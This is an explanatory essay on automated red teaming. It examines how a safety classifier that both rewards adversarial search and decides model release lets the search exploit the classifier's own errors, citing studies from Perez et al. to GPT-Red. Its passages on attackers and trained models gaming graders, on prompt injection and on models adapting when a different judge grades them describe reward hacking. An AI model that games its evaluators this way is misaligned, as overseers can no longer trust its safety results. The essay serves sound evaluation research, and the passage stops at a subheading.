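# Using one safety classifier both to search for attacks and to decide release

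## A safety classifier's two jobs: scoring attacks and deciding release

Automated red teaming uses software to look for inputs that make an AI model, called the target model, produce harmful output, so that the developer can fix the failures before release. The software, usually another language model, writes candidate inputs, sends them to the target model and tries to improve on the ones that work. This process is called adversarial search. Every reply must be judged, and there are often hundreds of thousands of them, more than people can read. Developers therefore use a safety classifier, which is any automated system that labels outputs as harmful or not harmful. Some safety classifiers are models trained on labelled examples, and others are general-purpose language models given written instructions to judge.

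The developer also has to decide whether the target model is fit for release. That decision is based on a release test, which measures how often the model still produces harmful output. A safety classifier often identifies the harmful outputs in this test too. If one classifier does both jobs, or two classifiers make the same mistakes, the search can exploit an error that the release test cannot reveal.

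### How to count a classifier's errors

Most safety classifiers produce a score, commonly a probability between 0 and 1 that an output is harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and every output that scores at or above it gets the label "harmful". A false positive is a harmless output with that label. A false negative is a harmful output without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that careful readers have sorted 1,000 replies into 100 harmful and 900 harmless ones, and that a classifier then labels the same replies:

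| | Label: harmful | Label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies (100) | 80 | 20 (false negatives) |
| Harmless replies (900) | 45 (false positives) | 855 |

Precision, the share of "harmful" labels that are correct, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall, the share of harmful replies that the classifier catches, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Someone who had only the labels would report that 12.5% of replies were harmful, when 10% actually were. False positives and missed harmful replies partly cancel in that total, so a total close to the truth is poor evidence that the individual labels are right. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives.

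Precision also depends on how many of the replies are harmful. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would catch about 8 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, and precision would fall to roughly 14%. A model close to release should likewise produce few harmful replies.

All of this requires knowing the right answers, and published figures often rest on something weaker. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, compared several automated judges at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. One commercial judge, TypeSafe Jev, had a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 66.5%; another, CLM-8B, had 66.8% and 90.0%. These figures measure agreement with a third judge, the language model Opus 4.8, whose logged verdicts served as the reference. One of the researchers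 then read 274 attacks that Opus had counted as successes even though its written reasons hinted at a different misbehaviour from the one the attack was meant to cause. All 274 had failed at their stated goal. The team picked these cases because they looked suspicious, so they don't give an overall error rate for Opus, but they do show that some of the reference verdicts were wrong.

The usual summary of an adversarial search is the attack success rate, which is the share of test goals for which the classifier labels at least one attempt "harmful". Some researchers instead report the share of single attempts that get this label, which gives a lower number for the same model.

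### The loop of Perez and colleagues

The basic design for training a language model to attack another one goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. It has three steps:

1. A "red" language model writes a test question, x.
2. The target model replies with a text, y.
3. A classifier, r(x, y), gives the probability that the reply is offensive, taking the question into account. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as offensive.

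The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and prompted to be respectful and polite. The red model was also Gopher. For the classifier, the team fine-tuned a smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. It correctly classified 84.5% of human-labelled conversations of that kind.

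Perez and colleagues first ran the loop without any optimisation. They had the red model continue a list of questions to ask someone until they had half a million different ones. The classifier labelled 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive. They then used the classifier's scores to find more questions that drew offensive replies. Showing the red model earlier questions, favouring those whose replies had scored high, brought the rate to 7.7%. Training the red model on the questions that had already worked brought it to 8.7%.

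Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely, drew replies that the classifier labelled offensive at a much higher rate. The reward for a question was −log(1 − r(x, y)), where r(x, y) is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a reward of about 0.7, 0.9 gives 2.3 and 0.99 gives 4.6, so the reward keeps rising long after the reply has crossed the threshold. Training of this sort tends to collapse onto a single high-reward question, so the team added a penalty for drifting away from the red model's starting behaviour. The classifier labelled 13.9% of replies offensive with the strongest penalty they tried, 27.7% with the middle one and 42.3% with the weakest. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible,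 what would you do?" By the same classifier's count, questions written by human adversaries drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time.

The classifier r selected the examples, supplied the reward and produced the percentages. The rise from 3.7% to 42.3% is therefore a rise in the share of replies that r labelled offensive, after training meant to raise r's score. Much of it may well be a real rise in offensive replies, since the chatbot's printed answers include plain insults and threats. Other labels are easier to dispute. The classifier labelled 46.3% of the replies that mention "invisibility" offensive, and in one printed example the chatbot chooses that superpower because it would be useful for spying on people. Readers would disagree about whether that is offensive, and the percentages alone don't show how many replies in the "invisible" run were like it.

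Perez and colleagues caught one systematic error in the classifier. It labelled 3.5 times as many of the red model's questions offensive as it did the chatbot's replies. In its training data, a human trying to provoke the chatbot always spoke first, so utterances in odd-numbered turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, and the classifier had learned position in the conversation as a sign of offence. When the team put "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to the second turn, the share of questions labelled offensive fell by a factor of 3.5. Running the same classifier again on the original text would have reproduced the error exactly.

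If a classifier gives many false positives, they advised using it only to find candidates for other classifiers or human annotators to check. They considered false negatives worse because those hide whole kinds of failure, so they suggested lowering the threshold, even though this produces more false positives.

### OpenAI's combined reward

In 2024 a team at OpenAI tried to make the search less repetitive by giving the attacker a specific goal each time and a reward to match. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. For attempts to elicit unsafe content, they scored the reply y by averaging two judgements:

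R(y) = 0.5 × R_rule(y) + 0.5 × R_moderation(y)

R_rule is the probability that a language model answers "yes" to a question written for the attack's specific goal, such as whether the reply explains in detail how to embezzle money. R_moderation is the score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier of unsafe text. The full reward multiplies the average of these two scores by terms for the attack's similarity to an example, its difference from earlier attempts and its length.

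The team evaluated attacks on 654 goals kept out of training and judged success by the Moderation API's highest category score, with a threshold of 0.5. The reported success rate therefore left out the rule-based judgement, which was the other half of the reward. For comparison, the team trained attackers in the manner of Perez and colleagues, with the Moderation API as the only judge of success. Those attackers succeeded 96% of the time by the Moderation API's scores and 0% of the time by the rule-based judgement. The team's own methods, which had both judgements in the reward, succeeded between 79% and 89% of the time by the Moderation API's scores and between 3% and 15% of the time by the rule-based judgement.

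Beutel and colleagues attribute this to the attackers concentrating on the Moderation score and largely ignoring the rule. Averaging the two scores allows this, because a reply with full marks from the Moderation API and none from the rule still earns 0.5. Multiplying them, an alternative the team mentions, would give that reply zero. The gap between the counts does not prove that the Moderation API was wrong, because the rule is narrower and a reply can be unsafe without fulfilling the particular goal. Still, the same attackers succeeded nearly always or never depending on the grader, and the paper's main results table reports results from the grader that was also in the reward.

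The figures also depend on how attempts are counted. They are averages over ten attempts per goal. If only the best attempt in each series counts, both the Moderation-only attackers and the team's multi-step attackers reach 100%.

In a separate experiment, the same team attacked GPT-4 Turbo with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The rule-based judgement was the only measure of success in the reward, and it also graded the final result. The team wrote that because automated graders are used both as rewards and in evaluation, a red-teaming model may get credit for finding a weakness in the grader rather than in the target, which they called an open problem.

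### A current system

These two studies targeted models that are now long out of date. GPT-Red is an example of the current scale. OpenAI trained this attacker with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of self-play in which the attacker trains against a varied group of defender models while the defenders train to resist it. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, and used GPT-Red again to measure that model's robustness.

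The scoring depends on the kind of attack. For many of the direct prompt injections, ordinary code can check whether the attack succeeded, for instance by testing whether the defender revealed a secret number. No such check exists for attempts to get around a refusal, so the team used written rubrics to score how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Training pushes this score up for the attacker and down for the defender, so both models learn from any blind spot in the rubric grader. The team also rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content or did not look like a plausible conversation, because these could score well without being useful attacks.

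To evaluate GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues held back the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area of use, the whole area of software-writing agents, and a set of attacks by human red-teamers. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in the first three groups, and all of the human ones. The grader had recorded one successful attack in the human set, but human inspection showed that this was a grading mistake. Holding back attacks and tasks is a good test of whether robustness carries over to new inputs. Holding back the grader is a separate precaution, because new attacks scored by the old grader are still subject to its errors.

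### Five places where a classifier can enter development

Search is only one of the stages at which a safety classifier can shape a model. There are five:

1. **Search objective.** The classifier supplies the score that adversarial search tries to raise, as r(x, y) did for Perez and colleagues. In the bank's system that Liu and colleagues describe, a judge gives each reply a compliance score between 0 and 1, the attacker's reward is one minus that score, and anything below 0.25 counts as a break.
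2. **Training-data filter.** The classifier removes harmful text before the target model learns from it. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, list the cleaning of pretraining data with safety classifiers among the standard steps of development.
3. **Safety-training reward.** The classifier scores the target model's own replies, and training makes the well-scored ones more likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an example with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. With a guard classifier as the only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by that measure, largely by refusing a great many requests. A mixed reward that penalised excessive refusal avoided most of this.
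4. **Deployed filter.** The classifier runs beside the finished product and blocks outputs, or the requests that lead to them, while people use it.
5. **Release test.** The classifier counts the failures on which the developer bases its decision to deploy.

Overlap means that the release test shares something with at least one of the other four. The simplest case is using the same classifier in two places, but two classifiers with different names also overlap if they misjudge the same outputs.

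Sharing a classifier among the first four places is common and may be deliberate. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a single evaluator model scores the target's replies, and those scores go into both the attacker's and the target's rewards. This becomes overlap when that evaluator, or one with the same errors, also certifies the result. The Qwen team partly separated the two roles. They tracked the safety rate during training with one of their own Qwen3Guard classifiers, then used WildGuard, a classifier from another group, for the final figure, a rise from about 60 to over 97 with the mixed reward. This is better than reusing the training classifier, but how much better depends on how often the two classifiers make the same mistakes, and we can't tell that from their different names.

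How much of the scoring is shared between training and evaluation can vary even within one study. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an attacker using a language-model judge and automatically written rubrics as its reward. They evaluated it on new prompts for the goals it had trained on, using the same rubrics and a larger judge from the Qwen3 family. The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% for the same model before training. For goals it had never trained on, they used detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool, that had not been used in training. The corresponding success rates were 29.35% and 20.87%.

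The gain fell from 51 points to 8.5 when both the judge and the goals changed, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from using an independent judge. On some of the new goals no attack succeeded, because the generated prompts had drifted away from what the detector was built to detect. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same attacks on the same goals with both the training judge and an independent one.

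## Why search finds a classifier's mistakes

Adversarial search keeps the attempts that the classifier scores highest. Some score high because the target model produced something harmful, and others because the classifier misjudged a harmless reply. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two, so the search collects both, and the mistakes can build up quickly.

### Repeated tries against a harmless model

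Suppose that the target model never produces harmful output, and that the classifier wrongly labels a fraction f of its replies "harmful". One reply avoids a false label with probability 1 − f. If the replies are independent, N of them all avoid it with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false label is

1 − (1 − f)^N

With f = 0.1%, this chance is 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.9% after 10,000. One such label is enough for a goal to count as broken, so a developer who allowed 10,000 tries per goal would record nearly every goal as broken even if the model were perfectly safe. The share of single attempts with that label would still be 0.1%, which is one reason to report it alongside the share of goals broken.

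Real failures add little to this background rate. Suppose the target model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the classifier catches 80% of those replies. With 1,000 tries per goal, the measured attack success rate is about 66%. If the developer then removes every real failure, the measured rate falls to 63%.

The formula requires tries to be independent and to carry the same risk f. Neither is quite true in practice. If the target model answers every attempt with the same refusal, and the classifier always gives the same text the same score, then a thousand tries are no more likely to produce a false positive than one. False positives may also cluster on a few goals, such as those whose harmless answers have to mention weapons. The table below shows the expected attack success rates for a target model that is never harmful. The false-positive rate averages 0.1% across goals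 in every column, but the spread between goals differs.

| Tries per goal | Every goal at 0.1% | One goal in ten at 1%, the rest at zero | Rates spread along a Beta curve (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 21% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 37% |

The last column follows a model from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They describe how risk varies between goals with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the attack success rate is then about 1 − cN^(−α), where c is a constant and a small α means slow growth. Using 100 attempts per goal, the team predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts to within about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a baseline method. Uneven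 risk therefore seems to describe real attacks better than a single f. But an attempt in their data succeeds when a judge labels it "harmful", and random variation in the judge's verdicts counts as part of each attempt. The formula therefore predicts the rate of "harmful" labels, including any false positives.

The simple formula is too pessimistic when attempts are uneven or repetitive. It is too optimistic when the search learns from its scores, because once the search finds a false positive, later attempts can imitate that kind of reply, and the false-positive rate per attempt rises above f. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary replies is therefore not an upper bound on the rate in a guided search.

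### The best score is partly luck

Labels are coarse, and most searches also use the score behind them. Suppose, as a simple model, that score = harm + error, where harm and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates averages about 4.6.

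How much of that 4.6 is harm? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general answer, which for means of zero is

E[harm | score] = score × Var(harm) / (Var(harm) + Var(error))

With equal variances, harm and error each make up half of the winning score, or about 2.3. The best of 10,000 candidates scores about 5.4, and half of that is also error. In this model, more search increases the error but doesn't change its share of the score. A more accurate classifier reduces that share. If the error had a quarter of the variance of harm, it would make up a fifth of the winning score.

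Economists and statisticians know this problem well. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average, because options with overly high estimates are more likely to be chosen. With three options of equal true value, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With 30 options, it is about two, according to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

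The curse weakens when one option is much better than the others. If the true values lie one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22 in their original paper. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07. An attack that is far more harmful than all the others will usually rank first because of its actual harm. A well-trained model near release is the harder case, because most of the candidates are about equally harmless and errors decide which one ranks first.

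*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bias in large online experiments, where companies use one experiment both to choose a product change and to estimate its effect. The bias grows with measurement noise and with the selection threshold. Measuring the winner again corrects the bias only if the error varies between measurements. If a language model acts as judge and its verdicts vary at random, a second reading of the winning reply will average 2.3 instead of 4.6, but a classifier that always gives the same text the same score will return 4.6 again.

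Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to adjust each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example, this halves the winning score. The adjustment requires knowing how large the errors are, and some readers of the essay objected that it is far from obvious which prior expectations to use. The adjustment also doesn't change the ranking when all the estimates are equally noisy.

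Noise causes more trouble when it is larger on some topics than on others. One reader gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labelled 50, which is almost exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of about 50. Similarly, a search across many topics will favour those where the classifier is least reliable.

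### When a few errors are enormous

Normal distributions produce very few extreme values. Heavy-tailed distributions produce more, which can have much worse consequences for search. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than every exponential function e^(−tx) with t > 0. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed a score that is the sum of true value and error. They studied how the average true value of candidates scoring above a cut-off changes as the cut-off rises.

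If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to that of candidates chosen at random, because a very high total almost always comes from an enormous error attached to an ordinary candidate. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps growing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

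Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which are trained to predict which reply people would prefer. They scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and ran an optimiser to find extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model gave ambiguous results on random text. This is mild reassurance at best, because they could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs and reward models are not safety classifiers.

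A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, and a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case, but this protection is limited. A harmless reply with a score of 0.99 is about as wrong as the scale allows, and no harmful reply can score much higher. And the reward that Perez and colleagues used, −log(1 − r), has no upper limit.

The light-tailed result also depends on the error being independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is right on average at every level of true value, but noisy only in the middle of the range. The highest scores nearly all come from the middle, because a large error there is much more likely than an equally extreme true value. Similarly, if a safety classifier handled plain cases well and borderline cases erratically, a long search against it would return borderline replies with high harm scores.

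### Overoptimisation curves

So far the candidates have come from a fixed distribution. Reinforcement learning changes that distribution, because the attacker learns to produce more of what scores well. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how this affects true quality. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model's replies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

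They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the optimised model produces output x, and Q(x) is the probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and it grows as the optimised model favours outputs that the starting model rarely produced. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

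Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. (This α is unrelated to the one in the Beta curve.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a fit made afterwards. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

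In adversarial search, the attacker corresponds to the optimised language model, the safety classifier to the proxy, and the harm that careful readers would find to the gold score. If similar curves apply, an attacker's measured success will keep rising after real harm has levelled off or begun to fall. Hardening, which optimises for a lower score, would accumulate false negatives in the same way. However, these experiments concerned the quality of an assistant's answers, and their gold score came from another model of the same general kind. They suggest a pattern to look for in attacks, but can't be used to estimate its size.

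Later work supports the general shape more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline.

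The newest test is much larger. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion and as many as 8,192 candidate replies per prompt. They propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K is well above log M, more optimisation brings no further real gain and risks a loss. For best-of-n, K is close to log n, so the number of candidates worth drawing should grow roughly in proportion to the training data. The gain itself grows slowly. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range that the team tested, increases √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

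With noise-free labels, the predicted dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, though a plain log M curve did nearly as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback, which is close to the example of the 1,000 candidates. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a model against the proxy.

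However, independent normal errors can't explain why the gold score falls, because under that model a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to replies outside the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues think that error and true value are probably related, because replies that exploit the proxy may have features that make them worse. Both explanations could be true, and either would mean that the errors change in kind as the search moves away from ordinary text.

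### Four problems with different remedies

People often describe all of this with the popular form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four types (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial). These types are useful here, but they don't exactly match the four problems a developer has to tell apart.

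**Selection magnifies random error.** This is the optimizer's curse, which corresponds to regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest type of Goodhart to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. It can happen without strange inputs or learning. Fresh readings with independent errors will expose it.

Search can reach inputs unlike the classifier's training data, where the relationship between score and harm changes. This is called extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length far beyond the point where it helps. A model with this flaw can still score ordinary answers very accurately.

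*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) bounds the loss from choosing the highest-scoring option. If the score differs from the true value by at most ε for every option the search could reach, the chosen option's true value is at most 2ε below that of the best option. The score can understate the best option by up to ε and overstate the chosen one by up to ε. The bound holds only if ε covers the error on every reachable option, and a low average error on a benchmark is little evidence about the worst error among all possible replies.

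Causal Goodhart can add to this problem. It arises when a feature accompanies harm without causing it, so that more of the feature doesn't mean more harm. For example, the offence classifier of Perez and colleagues had learned to treat a text's position in the conversation as a sign of offence. The remedy for both types is to label some of the outputs the search found and retrain the classifier on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the optimisation into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. Their estimate rests on simplifying assumptions that they did not test, and the split would not change the regressional part of the error.

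A model can overfit to a finite set of prompts even when the classifier is perfect. If a developer adjusts a model until it refuses all 200 test prompts, every label may be correct, yet the model may still fail on a new prompt. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the measure is performance on a particular sample. Testing the model on new prompts will reveal the problem, but running a different classifier on the old ones will not.

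*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversarial Goodhart, in which someone tries to game the chosen measure. An attacker model that learns by trial and error can find replies the classifier misjudges without representing the classifier. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes a similar distinction between agents that stumble into such failures and agents that exploit them intentionally. The resulting text may be identical in both cases, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as whether a model changes its behaviour when it learns that a different judge will grade it.

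The difference matters for prediction because a model that reasons about its evaluator can adapt when the evaluator changes. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 series models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

### Do limits on search solve the problem?

In practice, developers limit the search. They penalise an attacker for drifting from its starting behaviour, reward it for variety and stop after a fixed budget. These limits might be enough if the trouble comes from too much optimisation.

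Drift penalties do reduce it. In the experiments of Perez and colleagues, the share of replies labelled offensive was about a third as large under the strongest penalty as under the weakest. But false positives can be very close to ordinary behaviour. For the harmless target model with f = 0.1%, raising the share of false positives among its replies from 0.1% to 10%, with everything else left in proportion, takes a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats. Making every reply a false positive would take 6.9 nats, still less than best-of-n sampling with 10,000 candidates. A drift penalty is the same for these replies as for real failures that are equally rare.

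Heavy-tailed errors make this worse. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with such errors, the average score can rise without limit at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true value. An attacker needs only a few replies with enormous errors. A KL penalty gives good results if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, so whether it helps depends on facts about the classifier that a developer may not know.

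Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties and found that, at any given distance from the starting model, a penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though they warned that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Stopping the search early can work well if one knows when to stop. But the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has peaked, so one can't find the peak from the proxy score alone. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. could find it because they had a gold model. A developer would need some independent measure of harm. A very small search budget avoids most of the false positives, but it also misses real failures. Feng et al. point out that real attackers can automate thousands of attempts, and that tests with few attempts underestimate the risk.

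Rewards for diversity discourage a search from repeating similar successes. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that subtracts a penalty from the classifier's score when a new test input's wording overlaps with that of earlier successes. In one chatbot test limited to 20,000 queries, a version of the method found more than three times as many successful inputs as the comparison methods, and the inputs were more varied. However, an input counted as a success whenever the classifier scored the chatbot's reply above zero.

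A penalty of this kind stops an attacker from repeating one lucky phrase, and it can reduce false positives if they all come from a single narrow topic. But it doesn't favor a harmful reply over a harmless one with the same score. If the classifier has many unrelated weaknesses, the search will find a variety of them, which may make the result look more convincing. Human readers will at least see several kinds of mistake instead of hundreds of copies of one.

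## What happens in experiments when attacks are optimised against a classifier

Rainbow Teaming, an automated red-teaming method from 2024, is designed to produce varied attacks, but its first version still filled up with false positives. The method keeps attack prompts in an archive, sorted into cells by kind of attack, and repeatedly rewrites them to make new ones. A new prompt replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher. In the first version, the score was the probability that the target model's reply was unsafe, as estimated by a reward model acting as a classifier.

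*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about AI systems that surprised their developers, includes an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project. The rewritten prompts became so unlike ordinary text that they confused not only the target model, as intended, but also the classifier. The classifier then began to label safe replies unsafe, the search favoured the prompts that drew those replies, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work.

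An archive preserves such errors because it replaces the entry in a cell only when a new one scores higher. A false positive that scores 0.97 therefore stays in its cell even if the search later finds a real attack that scores 0.90. Each additional cell is also another opportunity for a classification error.

The developers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares candidates with each other, which Samvelyan says was more resilient. This may be because a refusal is easier to recognise as harmless beside a reply that complies, whereas a classifier scores it alone. The advantage would shrink in a cell where every reply is harmless, because the judge still has to pick a winner. Samvelyan gives no numbers, so we know the failure happened in a serious project, but not how much of the archive was false or how much the new judge helped.

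Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each required. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the writer began adding comments that named skills the code didn't need, and the labeller included those skills in its labels. The developers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. This fix is harder to apply in red teaming, because a classifier often needs the attack prompt to interpret the reply.

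### Two classifiers, one attacker

The Rainbow Teaming example has no controlled comparison. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) came closer to one in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* by training the same kind of attacker against the same target with two different classifiers.

Their attacker was GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it as a GFlowNet, so it learned to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to the prompt's reward. This discouraged it from settling on a single best prompt. The reward was the product of two terms. One rose with the classifier's probability that the target's reply was toxic, and the other with the prompt's naturalness, measured by its probability under the attacker's original model. In a final stage, they retrained the original model on the high-scoring prompts found during GFlowNet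 training.

In one test, the target was Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model with safety training, and the reward came from a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model. The attacker learned to write requests that the target refused, but whose refusals the classifier scored as toxic. The paper gives four examples, three of which ask for ways to harm an invented group of people. The hate-speech classifier gave the four refusals scores of 0.72, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.96. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier built on a larger language model, scored the same exchanges between 0.00 and 0.02. Two other reinforcement-learning methods exploited the hate-speech classifier in the same way.

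The reward for natural prompts did not prevent this. All four prompts are short, ordinary sentences, which fits the earlier point that false positives can lie close to normal behaviour. The refusals repeat much of the request, including the mention of violence and the group's name, and the classifier may have been reacting to those words.

The team kept the hate-speech classifier for two targets without safety training, GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, and several of those models' published replies are plainly hateful. A classifier can therefore work tolerably on a model that rarely refuses but fail on one that usually does. A developer who checked it only on the first kind of model would run into its errors after safety training started to work.

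For targets with safety training, the team used Llama-Guard for both the reward and the evaluation. Llama-Guard classified replies from Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, as toxic for 85% of the best attacker's prompts. After the team trained Gemma to refuse prompts like these, the figure fell to about 4%. Neither figure is backed by human labels or a third classifier, and some of the printed successes are doubtful. One, which scored 0.85, is a reply about the benefits of making "fake jackets" for Australian shops that sell alcohol, and mentions increased sales. The comparison shows that Llama-Guard avoided one gross error made by the hate-speech classifier, but four chosen examples can't give an error rate for either classifier.

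### The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by a team at the Technical University of Munich and the Mila institute in Montreal, has what the earlier work lacks, which is thousands of human judgements of outputs that attacks had produced. The team worked as follows:

1. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in the test set of HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark.
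2. They ran five attack methods against four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, and Qwen-3-32B.
3. A judge called StrongREJECT scored every reply between 0 and 1, and the team kept the replies that scored above 0.5.
4. People rated replies from this group from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

This produced 6,642 labels. The team supplied 2,370, and raters hired through Labelbox, a data-labelling company, supplied the other 4,272. The hired raters first had to pass a ten-example quiz. The team later reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of their verdicts on whether a reply was harmful. Raters judged whether the model had gone along with the request and ignored whether its answer would work, so useless instructions could count as harmful.

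Even by that generous standard, the raters found only 1,437 of the replies (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. StrongREJECT therefore had a precision of 22% in this sample, meaning that nearly four in five of its "harmful" labels were wrong. The paper's text swaps the two percentages, but its remark that labels become rarer as the rating rises agrees with the counts.

This is roughly what we would expect, since one of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request and most attempts produced refusals or irrelevant text, which gave StrongREJECT many chances to score a failed attempt as a success. Its 22% precision is specific to this mixture of attacks and models, and could be much higher or lower on another.

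#### How far each attack uses a judge

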